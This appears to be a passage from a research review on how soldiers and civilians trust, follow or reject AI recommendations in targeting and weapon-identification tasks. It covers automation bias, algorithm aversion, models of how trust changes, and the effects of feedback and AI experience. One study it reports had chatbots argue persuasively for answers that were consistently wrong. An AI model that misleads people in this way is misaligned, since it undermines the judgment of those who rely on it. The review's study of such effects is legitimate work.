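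The labels had no statistically significant effect in either series. The object did, at least in the cabin series, where its coefficient in the sharper clips was −1.72 on a log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.18. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a fuller report on the same experiment, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues convert this to percentages for a stranger in military clothing with a wrong label on the screen. The predicted chance of a correct decision was 93.7% if the stranger had a rifle and 32.1% if the stranger had a camera.

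The model predicts that cadets would shoot about two-thirds of these people with cameras. The researchers chose a camera with an unusual shape because soldiers do meet unfamiliar objects. A correct label could have helped with such an object, but the model estimates that replacing the wrong label with a correct one would raise the chance of sparing the person only from 32% to about 35%.

The cadets were probably too quick to shoot, although the researchers also conclude that they hesitated. The researchers seem to have misread their figures for the sharper clips, which were 96.1% correct for withholding fire and only 68.9% for shooting. The chart behind these figures divides the results by what the cadets decided, so 68.9% is probably the share of shots that hit an armed person. If so, nearly a third of the shots hit someone holding a camera or a phone. Shooting too quickly would also fit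 the model's prediction for the camera.

### What a null result from 81 people can show

The first 54 of the 81 cadets watched sharp clips, and the labels showed no effect. The researchers suspected that everything in the clips was too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the footage and showed it to the other 27. Each cadet saw six clips from each series, so the sharp cabin series produced 324 decisions, or about 108 for each of the three label conditions.

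That is enough to rule out an influence as strong as the robot's. If cadets had yielded to wrong labels as often as Holbrook's participants yielded to the robot, they would have released more than half of the people whose rifles were wrongly labelled. They released far fewer.

The experiment could have missed a smaller effect that an army would want to know about, such as a correct label saving one unarmed person in ten. A rough calculation from the published standard errors, assuming equal numbers of clips in each label condition, gives a wide range of possible effects for the sharp cabin clips. Compared with a wrong label, a correct one might have made cadets anywhere from 11 percentage points less likely to 17 points more likely to spare someone with a camera. For someone with a rifle, the range runs from 4 points less likely to 6 points more likely to make the correct decision.

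The blurred clips were the more interesting test but had half as many participants, so their margins of error are about 1.4 times as wide. The published model also assumes that a label shifts the odds equally for every object. If labels helped with cameras but not rifles, the model would average the two effects and understate the help with cameras.

The result is good evidence that the labels did not dominate the cadets' decisions, but weak evidence that the labels had no influence. Dobos and colleagues are rightly cautious about applying the result to real battlefields, but their statement that the labels had "no real impact" even in the experiment is stronger than the data support.

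The null result also doesn't show algorithm aversion. Half of the labels were wrong by design, so a cadet who ignored them all was acting sensibly. Ignoring labels that were right 95% of the time would be a much worse choice, but the experiment did not test that.

The labels also showed only what a person was carrying, such as a rifle, and the cadets had to judge hostile intent themselves. The briefing warned that civilians in the area carried weapons, so even a cadet who fully trusted a label had reason to keep watching the person, for example to see whether they took aim. Several participants said they concentrated on body language and movement because they thought software would struggle to interpret them.

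### Strike recommendations from software and from people

*Black Box Warfare*, by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, concerns a later decision, whether an officer should approve a strike on a target that someone has already selected. The researchers built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to their project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assess target intelligence from either AI or human analysts.

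In a study reported in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), participants approved strikes more readily based on input from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, and the gap was wider if the strike would cause high collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias, which goes against a common assumption among legal and ethical scholars that humans will approve whatever a targeting system recommends. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

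The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", but the aversion could still be small. If half of the 2,015 people took part in the first experiment, split evenly between the two sources, a gap of only six or seven percentage points in approvals would be statistically significant. A gap of that size would matter over thousands of strikes, but most individual decisions would be the same whichever source supplied the intelligence.

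The participants are much closer than students to the people who would use such a system, and the replica makes the screen more realistic. But they faced no enemy and no real casualties, and they knew researchers were studying them. Press accounts of Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza, described operators approving its suggestions within seconds, although *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says the early reporting is probably wrong.

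### Confidence, warnings and first answers

People's confidence in their own answers explains much of the difference between the robot and the video labels. Holbrook's participants had only glimpsed each photograph and could not check the symbol again. Their confidence in their first answers averaged about 55 out of 100. In the first experiment, it averaged 66 for answers they kept when the robot disagreed and 49 for answers they reversed. In the second, the averages were 67 and 50.

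The cadets could watch the stranger for the whole clip, and overwhelmingly felt they had decided correctly, even when they had not. Blurring the footage lowered the share of correct decisions from 77.6% to 69.4%, but cadets who saw the blurred clips were more confident than those who saw the sharp ones. The blurring made the task harder but did not make the cadets feel they needed help, which may be why the labels still had no detectable effect.

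Some cadets did say the labels influenced them. With blurred footage, cadets reported a positive effect on their decision in 37.7% of responses about correct labels and a negative effect in 45.2% of responses about wrong labels. Both figures were higher than with sharp footage. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspect that people approved of labels that confirmed what they already thought and disliked labels that contradicted it. That would explain why cadets could feel the labels had affected them yet make much the same choices.

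This is a problem if labels are meant to catch mistakes. People who are unsure will consult the machine, but an operator who confidently mistakes a camera for a rifle needs the label most and is probably the least inclined to believe it.

The cadets differed from Holbrook's participants in training as well as in what they could see, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of what they could see. The evidence from within Holbrook's experiments avoids that problem but is only correlational, because people who felt unsure may have differed in other ways from those who felt confident.

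Warnings do not explain the difference well. Dobos and colleagues suggest that cadets may have discounted the labels because the briefing said they could be inaccurate, but people followed Holbrook's robot even though it also came with a warning. Unlike Holbrook's participants, the cadets had a chance to catch the system's mistakes, and many said they stopped trusting it after the first one they noticed. A general warning may have little effect until people can connect it with an error they have noticed themselves.

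Asking for a first answer does not explain the difference either. People often suggest it as a protection against automation bias, because it makes operators think before the machine's view can influence them. Yet the cadets, who gave no first answer and saw the labels together with the video, were harder to sway than Holbrook's participants, who answered before getting the robot's view. A first answer may still help, since nobody ran the robot task without one, but it isn't enough when the person has no good evidence for that answer.

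Holbrook and colleagues propose testing two similar measures, requiring people to deliberate before the AI's advice appears and showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. Extra time might not help much when someone is trying to remember a symbol that flashed past, because they have little to deliberate about, whereas meal planners can reason about ingredients.

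The Israeli participants' resistance to the machine may have had more to do with the consequences of refusing than with high stakes. Their reluctance did grow with the expected collateral damage, but Holbrook's participants had just seen pictures of children and still gave way most of the time. Holbrook's participants had also been told that a spared enemy would kill civilians, so refusing to strike was not a safe option. An officer who declines a doubtful strike can usually wait for better intelligence, and has more reason to do so when many civilians are nearby.

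In *Black Box Warfare*, people were deciding whether to approve an attack, and Holbrook's participants resisted the robot more when its advice favoured an attack. Reluctance to kill on a machine's advice could therefore have contributed to both findings. Testing whether Israeli personnel distrust the software in general, or mainly when it recommends an attack, would require the replica to recommend calling off some planned strikes as well.

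### How the same officer can show both biases

The three studies measured different things. Holbrook and colleagues counted how often people switched to a machine's answer. Dobos and colleagues compared how often people decided correctly when given correct labels, wrong labels or no labels. *Black Box Warfare* compared approvals for software and human sources. A person can follow a machine far too often and still prefer a human source.

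| Quality of the recommendation | Approved if it comes from a human | Approved if it comes from software |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 80% |
| Unsound | 60% | 50% |

This officer approves fewer recommendations from software than equally good ones from people, which is algorithm aversion. The officer also approves half of the software's unsound recommendations, which is automation bias. An experiment that compared only the two sources would reveal the aversion but not the bias.

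When Shereshevsky reports no automation bias, the safest reading is that participants did not defer to software more than to human analysts. This finding is useful because many critics predicted that they would, but it doesn't establish that participants would have caught a bad target. Testing that would require planting recommendations that a careful officer ought to reject and counting how many the participants accepted.

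Holbrook's experiments have the opposite gap, because they had no human adviser. People might have followed a confident stranger with random opinions as often as they followed the machine. If so, the results would show how people treat advice when they are unsure, but reveal little about how they treat machines in particular. The West Point study by Kahn and colleagues includes both kinds of adviser and records a first answer, so it can better separate the two questions.

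A different weakness of the Australian measure is that it misses changes that cancel out. If the labels led ten cadets to correct a wrong decision and ten others to make a mistake, the share of correct decisions would stay the same, even though 20 decisions had changed. Asking cadets for an answer before showing the labels would have revealed those changes, but it would also have made the task less like real gunnery.

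### What explanations change

A recommendation that reads only "approve strike" gives an officer almost nothing to assess except its source. If the source is a human analyst, the officer can at least imagine how the analyst worked and whom to call with a question. Software output alone allows neither. The preference for human intelligence in *Black Box Warfare* may therefore have been partly a response to missing information, which would explain why more detail removed it.

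The abstract in Schneier's post attributes the change to "explainable AI" features, which show users what a system's recommendation is based on. According to a reader's comment under the post, the second experiment repeated the comparison between AI and human analysts but added three points of source data to each scenario. If so, the effect of the added detail was estimated by comparing two experiments, and differences between the two groups of participants could account for some of it.

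The disappearance of the gap also doesn't show whether people made better decisions. In the invented example, detail might only make the software more persuasive, so that the officer approved its recommendations as often as a human's, accepting 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones. Or it might help the officer tell strong intelligence from weak, so that the officer approved 90% of the sound recommendations and 30% of the unsound ones from either source. The gap closes in both cases. But if 20 of every 100 software recommendations are unsound, the number of bad strikes the officer approves rises from 10 to 12 in the first case and falls to 6 in the second.

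According to the abstract, the features promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", which suggests the better outcome. But it is hard to infer from approvals how carefully people thought. People may take longer over a detailed recommendation and feel more confident in it without getting better at rejecting bad ones. A system can also attach three convincing pieces of source data to the wrong person.

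An explanation is most useful if it gives the operator something to check independently. The Australian labels partly did this, because each box showed the cadet where to look. But for the oddly shaped camera, the word "camera" only contradicted what the cadet thought they saw. An enlarged still of the object might have worked better, because the cadet could then have looked for a lens or a barrel without relying on the software's judgment.

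## How the machine's successes and errors change later delegation

Operators who work with the same machine for weeks can judge it by its record. To do this, they have to see how a task turned out, decide whether the machine caused the result, revise their belief about the machine, and act on that belief in their next decision. Suppose software tells an aircraft crew that a boat is "armed", but a patrol ship's crew boards it and finds only fishing rods. If the aircraft crew hear about this and blame the software rather than a dirty lens, they will probably expect more false alarms and check the next label more carefully. If any of these steps fails, they will treat the next label like the last one.

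Operators usually get clearer feedback when they delegate dangerous tasks than when they delegate judgements. A crew that sends an uncrewed aircraft towards a boat soon knows whether the aircraft survived, but if the crew accepts the label "unarmed" and flies on, it may never find out whether the label was right. Clear feedback on damage probably helped players of the Georgia Tech reconnaissance game learn to send the agent after weapons.

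### A model of how trust changes

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned the revision of belief into a short calculation. Their model keeps two running totals for each operator, α for good experiences with the machine and β for bad ones. It treats trust as a Beta distribution, a probability curve that runs from 0 to 1, and predicts the average of that curve:

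trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a different fixed weight to β. The starting values of α and β represent the operator's opinion of the machine before seeing it work. Guo and Yang illustrate the model with weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. The table applies those weights to an invented operator who starts with an α of 60 and a β of 40.

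| Trial | Result | α | β | Trust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | – |
| 1 | Success | 80 | 40 | 0.67 | +0.07 |
| 2 | Success | 100 | 40 | 0.71 | +0.05 |
| 3 | Failure | 100 | 90 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| 4 | Success | 120 | 90 | 0.57 | +0.05 |
| 5 | Success | 140 | 90 | 0.61 | +0.04 |

Trust ended almost where it began, even though the machine succeeded four times out of five. But with these weights and starting totals that add up to 100, an operator whose trust is below one third would gain more trust from a success than they would lose from a failure.

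Trust also becomes steadier with experience, because each new result is a smaller part of the total. If the same operator saw 80 successes and 20 failures, one more failure would lower their trust by only 0.01. This is useful if the machine stays the same, as Guo and Yang assume. But if a software update then cut its accuracy from 80% to 50%, the experienced operator would need about 41 more trials before their trust fell below 0.5, while a newcomer with the original totals would typically need only two.

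If *r* is the machine's reliability, trust eventually settles at

*r* × success weight ÷ [*r* × success weight + (1 − *r*) × failure weight]

For a machine that is right 80% of the time, this gives a trust level of 0.62, compared with 0.80 if successes and failures had equal weight. An operator who gives failures more weight therefore has a trust level below the machine's true reliability, which may be sensible if a failure does more harm than a success does good.

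In the model, a missed weapon and a false alarm are the same kind of failure. The operator's goals can also affect what counts as a failure. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reuses the model with a drone that scans sites for threats, and its simulated humans judge the machine by the rewards that follow its recommendations. Two people who value those rewards differently could judge the same event in opposite ways. If an agent identifies a weapon but is shot down, one operator may see a success and another a failure.

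### The experiments behind the model

The idea that trust falls faster than it rises is much older than the model. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant over three days. Their trust rose slightly while a pump worked properly, then fell sharply after each of two faults.

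Guo and Yang tested their model on data from an earlier simulated surveillance mission, in which 39 people steered four drones with a joystick and looked for threats in the drones' images. Each task had its own display, and participants could see only one at a time. An automatic detector reported danger and was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant. Participants rated their trust in the detector after each of 100 trials.

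Most participants started with a fairly good opinion of the drones, and for most of them failures affected trust more than successes did. The model's trust predictions were typically off by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 and 14 for two older models. These predictions relied on each person's first ten trust ratings and every tenth rating after that. When the model received a rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 8.5 points.

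The model also did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang call people whose trust swung widely "oscillators". Others, the "disbelievers", gave consistently low ratings, including four who almost always reported very little trust. A better detector would probably have done little to change these people's minds. The analysis covers only the trust people reported, so it does not show whether the disbelievers also relied on the detector less.

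Yang and colleagues measured changes in trust more closely in a non-military memory task. Each of 75 people chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation, chose again and learned whether the final choice was correct. They then rated their trust from 0 to 100.

| Person's first answer | Machine's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
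| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered trust roughly three times as much as right advice raised it. People also lost more trust when they gave up a correct answer to follow bad advice than when they ignored the advice (p = 0.01). The advice was equally bad in both cases, so the difference came from the outcome. If the same thing happens with weapons, a gunner who notices in time that the software has mistaken a camera for a rifle will lose less trust in it than one who shoots.

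The machine's overall reliability affected how often each of these kinds of change occurred, but did not significantly affect the size of individual changes. By the last trial, average trust was 57 for the 70% reliable machine, 74 for the 80% reliable machine and 82 for the 90% reliable machine.

Operators can also learn when a machine fails, which a single trust score does not capture. Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours*, had 30 people defend cities from missiles in a computer game. An agent helped aim the gun, but only the human could fire, and they could take over the aiming at any time. Some agents always missed in the same direction, such as above and to the right of the target, while others missed unpredictably. The two kinds of agent performed equally well on their own, but people trusted and relied on the predictable ones more and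 did better with them.

Guo and Yang's model would predict the same trust whether the software's errors follow a pattern or seem random, because it only counts successes and failures. But an operator who learns that the software confuses one type of camera with a rifle can check that label and accept the others, which isn't possible if the errors seem random.

### Trust in a system that looks for troops

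*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) tracked trust during a more military task. Twelve participants worked with a simulated system that classified satellite data as showing troop movement or not. Two new classifications appeared every 30 seconds. Participants could accept a classification without looking, or open a review screen that showed three pieces of data and the system's stated confidence, and then agree or disagree. They also had to choose places on a map for the satellites to photograph, so every review left less time for that task.

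Each participant came in on four days and worked with a different version of the system each day. Two versions were right 84% of the time and two were right 67% of the time. The versions also differed in whether they used natural or terse, robotic language. Nobody told the participants how reliable each version was. Every 45 seconds, the task paused and they rated their trust in the system, producing 2,304 ratings in all.

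Some people's trust stayed high or low, while others' swung across almost the whole scale. The large swings would make sense if those people judged the system mainly by its latest answers. Only about three classifications appeared in the 45 seconds between ratings, so if errors came at random, the better versions would make no errors in about 59% of these intervals and the worse versions in about 30%. An interval without errors was therefore weak evidence of which version a participant had.

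With Guo and Yang's example weights, trust would settle at about 0.68 for the 84% versions and 0.45 for the 67% versions. Rindfuss and colleagues do not report average trust for each reliability level, so their results do not show whether people learned to tell the better versions from the worse ones.

The researchers mainly wanted to predict trust without interrupting the operator. They recorded heart activity, breathing, sweating, eye movements and two measures of brain activity, along with participants' clicks and background information. The resulting model explained about 64% of the variation in trust ratings from trials not used to train it, but it was less accurate for new people. Trust is also hard to separate from workload in such data, because someone who reviews fewer classifications may trust the system more or may be busy with the map.

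### From belief to the next choice

Most of the evidence on how beliefs about AI lead to later delegation is non-military. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found that people delegated more when they believed the AI was more accurate, and it also measured how those beliefs changed. In the experiment, 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy differed between tasks but stayed the same within each one. "Delegation" here meant accepting the AI's output, which is closer to taking advice than to sending an agent on a mission.

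People changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as the evidence justified. If a run of correct answers should have raised someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy from 60% to 70%, they typically raised it to about 65%. That average could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the people moved all the way and the rest did not move at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) therefore separates whether a person's stated belief moves from how far it moves. The difference matters for training because more practice may be enough for an operator who learns slowly but will not help one who never changes their mind.

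Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Someone who finished one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. If this also happens with military agents, operators could trust an aircraft's labels somewhat more than they should because it keeps surviving dangerous flights.

The evidence on self-confidence is less clear. The paper's abstract says that more confident people relied on the AI less even when their beliefs about it were the same, but its introduction says that confidence did not predict delegation once the analysis accounted for those beliefs.

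Delegation can also change when trust does not. Chiatti and colleagues showed engineering students AI answers about seven videos. With each successive video, the students' odds of intending a stronger form of delegation on a similar future task rose by 22%, after adjusting for trust. Trust showed no matching rise. Over the six steps from the first video to the seventh, the increase compounds to about 3.3 times the original odds, so a student with a 10% chance of choosing full delegation after the first video would have about a 27% chance after the seventh.

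The size of this effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for each step runs from 1.02 to 1.45, which compounds to between 1.1 and 9.3 times the original odds. Chiatti and colleagues also call the result exploratory. The students may have become more comfortable with the AI, or they may have been getting tired. Either explanation would be a concern on a long shift, because an operator could delegate more and more work without learning anything about the machine that justifies it.

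### When nobody tells the operator the right answer

People can be bad at judging a machine from its answers alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four non-military experiments in which people answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. The researchers controlled which answer the chatbot argued for. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they adopted a consistently right chatbot's answer 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one's 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they adopted the right chatbot's answer 38% of the time and the wrong one's 48%, so being consistently right gave the chatbot no advantage.

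Feedback did not fully protect people either. In the first experiment, students who had just learned that the chatbot was wrong four times out of four still adopted its next answer 61% of the time. They had felt unsure about that question, which probably made them easier to persuade. They noticed that the chatbot was often wrong, but rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations. An operator could face a similar problem with weapon labels, because poor software and an enemy who has learned to fool good software can produce the same mistakes but call for different responses.

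Operators who check the machine's answers still need to find out who was right. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) argues that people cannot learn from practice without correct feedback, and that novices may gain little from an assistant's errors unless someone explains them. A new analyst who checks a correct label and overrules it may believe that the software made the mistake.

Feedback can also mislead operators because they get it for only some of the machine's answers. In a hypothetical example, software checks 1,000 people at a gate, 20 of whom carry weapons. It flags 15 of the 20, along with 30 unarmed people. The guards search only the people it flags, so they discover the 30 false alarms but not the 5 armed people it missed.

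| What the software did | Number of people | Do the guards find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged an armed person | 15 | Yes |
| Flagged an unarmed person | 30 | Yes |
| Passed an armed person | 5 | Usually not |
| Passed an unarmed person | 950 | No |

The software is right in 96.5% of all cases but in only a third of the cases the guards can check. The guards may come to think it is poor overall, while learning nothing about the five weapons it missed. Searching a small random sample of the people it passes would give them some evidence about missed weapons, though they might need to search hundreds of people to find even one.

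### When operators correct the wrong thing

Even an operator who sees every result may not know what caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval game. Each player had five aircraft and up to seven minutes to protect one carrier and attack another. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend, and another recommended how many should attack. Players could see the score during the game, but it reflected many earlier decisions at once.

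The researchers analysed six games from each of 26 people. The best scores tended to come from sending defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser usually recommended sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of attacks mattered less than the defence. Yet after bad games, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late and kept the same defence. They were much less likely to switch after good games (p = 0.002).

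Parakh and Feigh conclude that players struggled to identify which adviser's recommendations needed correcting. This is plausible, but they inferred which adviser players blamed from how they played. After each game, they asked players whether either adviser had made a completely incorrect suggestion, but they have not analysed the answers. A player who correctly blamed the defence adviser could also have held back the attack to keep aircraft in reserve for defence. Nobody played a version with immediate feedback on each decision, so the experiment does not show that delayed feedback caused the problem.

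The design also made the advisers unusually hard to judge. The researchers used poorly trained advisers in the easy games and fully trained ones in the medium and hard games, so players were more likely to do well with the poorly trained advisers. Anyone who judged the advice by the final score could easily have concluded that those advisers were the better ones.

The same confusion could arise after a strike on the wrong building. The cause could be an old photograph, software that mislabelled a vehicle or another program that ranked the target too highly. An operator who knows only that the strike went wrong might stop using the labelling software, even if the photograph caused the error. To identify the cause, the operator would need a record of what each system contributed and when.

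### Rare errors and unseen errors

Operators may need a long time to learn how often a machine fails when its failures are rare. If it is wrong once in 100 cases, about 61% of operators will see no errors in their first 50 cases. One of them may conclude that it never fails, while a colleague who happened to see an error from the same machine on the first day may refuse to use it again.

Giving up on a machine too early can be especially hard to correct with delegation. An operator who rejects a machine's advice still sees its answers and can notice when they turn out to be right, but one who stops sending an agent on missions gets no further evidence about how well it would do. One early failure can therefore stop the operator from learning more about the agent, even if it would have succeeded on the next 20 missions.

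Too much trust can also keep operators from seeing evidence. In the satellite task, participants could catch an error by opening the review screen, but someone who trusted the system had less reason to open it. Suppose an operator reviews one in five classifications from the system that is 67% accurate, catches every error among those, and assumes the rest are correct. The operator then notices errors in only 6.6% of all classifications. With Guo and Yang's example weights, the operator's trust would settle at about 0.85, compared with 0.68 for an operator who reviews every classification from the 84% system.

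The problem comes from counting unchecked answers as successes. If the operator chose classifications to review at random and counted only those, their trust in the 67% system would settle at 0.45, the same as if they had checked everything, but it would take five times as long.

Overrating a machine may also reduce the practice that operators need to catch its errors. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models mathematically how human skill and delegation change together. In the model, delegation grows until people's skill reaches the level they believe the AI has, so people who overrate the AI may keep handing over more work even when they are better at it. For example, an operator with a skill of 0.80 will keep delegating more to an AI whose true skill is 0.70 if they believe it is 0.85. This result is theoretical and does not show how quickly real operators would lose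 their skills.

A fixed rule could help, such as reviewing a random one in five classifications however well the machine seems to be doing. The operator would keep practising and seeing errors even as their trust grew. But this works only if they can recognise an error from the data on the screen or learn the correct answer later.

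## What earlier experience with AI and military training change

Operators also bring earlier experience to the task. A programmer who knows a lot about AI in general knows how such systems tend to fail. A drone operator who has flown fifty missions with one particular agent knows what that agent does when it is damaged. A coastguard officer who has spent ten years telling fishing boats from smugglers' boats can spot a wrong label without knowing anything about the software.

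Different kinds of experience may affect delegation in different ways. In the Georgia Tech reconnaissance game, people who had learned about the game's particular agent sent it after weapons more often, while people who knew about AI in general may have done so less often.

### AI experience in the reconnaissance game

Before the game, Bowers and colleagues asked participants whether they had experience with AI or machine learning. Participants with experience ordered the agent to identify weapons 25% of the time, compared with 35% for those without. The difference was not significant (p = 0.192).

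Even if the gap is real, its cause is unclear. People who know how easily software fails may have wanted to keep the agent out of trouble, or to do the harder job themselves. Any doubts about the agent's accuracy would have been misplaced, because it never made a wrong identification.

AI experience also had an odd relationship with the quiz about the agent's behaviour.

| Average quiz score (out of 3) | With AI experience | Without AI experience |
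|---|---|---|
| Groups that read about the agent or practised with it | 1.45 | 2.11 |
| Control group | 1.69 | 1.14 |

Bowers and colleagues had expected AI experience to help. They suggest that experienced people applied ideas about such agents that did not fit this one. One question was whether the agent would fly to a distant cluster of targets or to a single one nearby. A programmer might expect a well-designed agent to choose the cluster, but this agent goes to the nearest target. In the control group, which had neither read about the agent nor practised with it, educated guesses about AI may have helped. People without AI experience had misconceptions too, such as assuming that every machine-learning system keeps learning while it works.

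This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a small sample. The control group's averages are consistent with 13 people with AI experience and seven without. If one of those seven had answered one more question correctly, their average would have risen from 1.14 to 1.29.

General knowledge of AI may also be a poor guide to how well someone uses it at work. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) studied two cohorts of 13 trainees in a US Navy robotics course. The trainees improved at practical tasks, but their scores on a general AI test did not rise. Those scores also did not broadly predict how well the trainees did in a competition modelled on the job, where one task was to choose and label training data for a robot's AI model.

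A test built around naval scenarios did better. In one question, engineers' reports described landing-gear faults only as a "mechanical issue", and trainees had to work out that this vague label would make it harder for an AI model to learn. Scores on the test correlated highly with scores on some of the practical tasks. However, the test was part of the competition, so people who tried harder that day could have done well on both the test and the tasks.

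### The proposed curve from aversion to bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the largest study of how people's background in AI affects target identification. It surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aeroplanes and used a short guide to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

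Participants began with five practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. After their first answer, they usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

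Horowitz and Kahn predicted that reliance on AI would rise and then fall with experience. They expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, and people who know a little to rely on it too much because they think they understand it but do not know its limits. They expected people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as is warranted. The prediction draws on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

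The researchers measured three aspects of each person's AI background: how much they had heard or read about AI, how much they had used it or programmed, and how well they did on two quiz questions. The table shows the predicted chance that someone would change their answer after advice from the algorithm.

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
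| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise and fall is statistically significant, but it includes every change of answer after AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it is not a curve of automation bias. Under the theory, the 20% switching rate at the low end is aversion and the 16% rate at the high end is appropriate reliance. The second group switched even less than the first, so switching rates alone can't justify those labels.

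The high end of the curve is also the least certain. In the fitted model, a score of *b* on the combined index changes the logarithm of the odds of switching by

1.289*b* − 1.547*b*²

In this formula, the chance of switching peaks at a score of about 0.42 and falls to 16% at a score of 1. But nobody scored above about 0.9, where the chance is about 19%, nearly the same as for people with no AI background. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so most of the sample falls below the formula's peak. In the simple averages, switching peaks much lower, near the typical score of about 0.2, so it is hard to say what level of AI knowledge goes with the most switching.

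Horowitz and Kahn give better evidence in an appendix, which examines whether people's switches corrected a mistake or introduced one. Among people who did badly during practice, the share of switches that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that people with more AI background were better at choosing when to switch, which is closer to what a commander would want to know.

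Participants who were worse at the task also changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. But the average practice score was only 2.65 out of 5, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Many participants had little idea which aircraft were hostile, so deferring to a supposedly well-tested algorithm would often have been reasonable.

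### Familiarity and support for autonomous weapons

People who are comfortable with AI in everyday life are not necessarily comfortable with AI weapons. In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) analysed surveys of 1,000 US adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020, before chatbots became widely popular. In the 2020 survey, people with more AI experience and knowledge were 6% to 10% more supportive of self-driving vehicles, autonomous surgery and automated cyber defence, but their support for autonomous weapons was not significantly higher.

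The effect came mostly from using AI rather than from answering questions about it correctly. People who used AI at home or at work tended to be more supportive of autonomous weapons, but the overall measure was not linked to support. About 11% of respondents had served in the military, and they were no more supportive of these weapons than the others.

Horowitz and colleagues also argue that familiarity can increase doubt, because people may resist handing over a task they are used to doing themselves. This could apply to an experienced aircrew that has always identified its own targets. The evidence is thin, though, and comes mainly from cars. More than 60% of people who had used ride-sharing apps supported self-driving vehicles, compared with 42% of those who never had, so people who already let someone else drive were more open to letting a machine do it. In a more direct comparison,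 people without a driving licence were slightly more supportive than those with one, but the difference was not significant, and only 123 people had no licence.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

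The researchers had reasons to expect either result. Officers who feel pressure to act quickly might defer to a machine too readily, but West Point teaches its cadets about military technology and the responsible use of AI. The researchers looked for errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
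| Trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Counted as rejecting the AI's correct answer | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public (p < 0.001), even though their general trust in AI was slightly higher. They were more likely to call AI exciting and to see beneficial uses for it, but less likely to think it is more accurate than people.

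Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had had extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was still under way (p < 0.001). It made little difference to them whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human. Among the 702 members of the public, the equivalent figures for testing were 11.7% and 11.4%. (The overall switching rates elsewhere in the paper are about twice as high as these, so the contrast within each group is more informative than the levels.)

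This is a sensible way to treat advice, and armies could encourage it by telling operators how thoroughly a system has been tested. In the experiment, however, chance determined whether the advice was right, so the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. Cadets who believed the description were reasoning well, but it could not help them identify more aircraft correctly.

### What the error rates count

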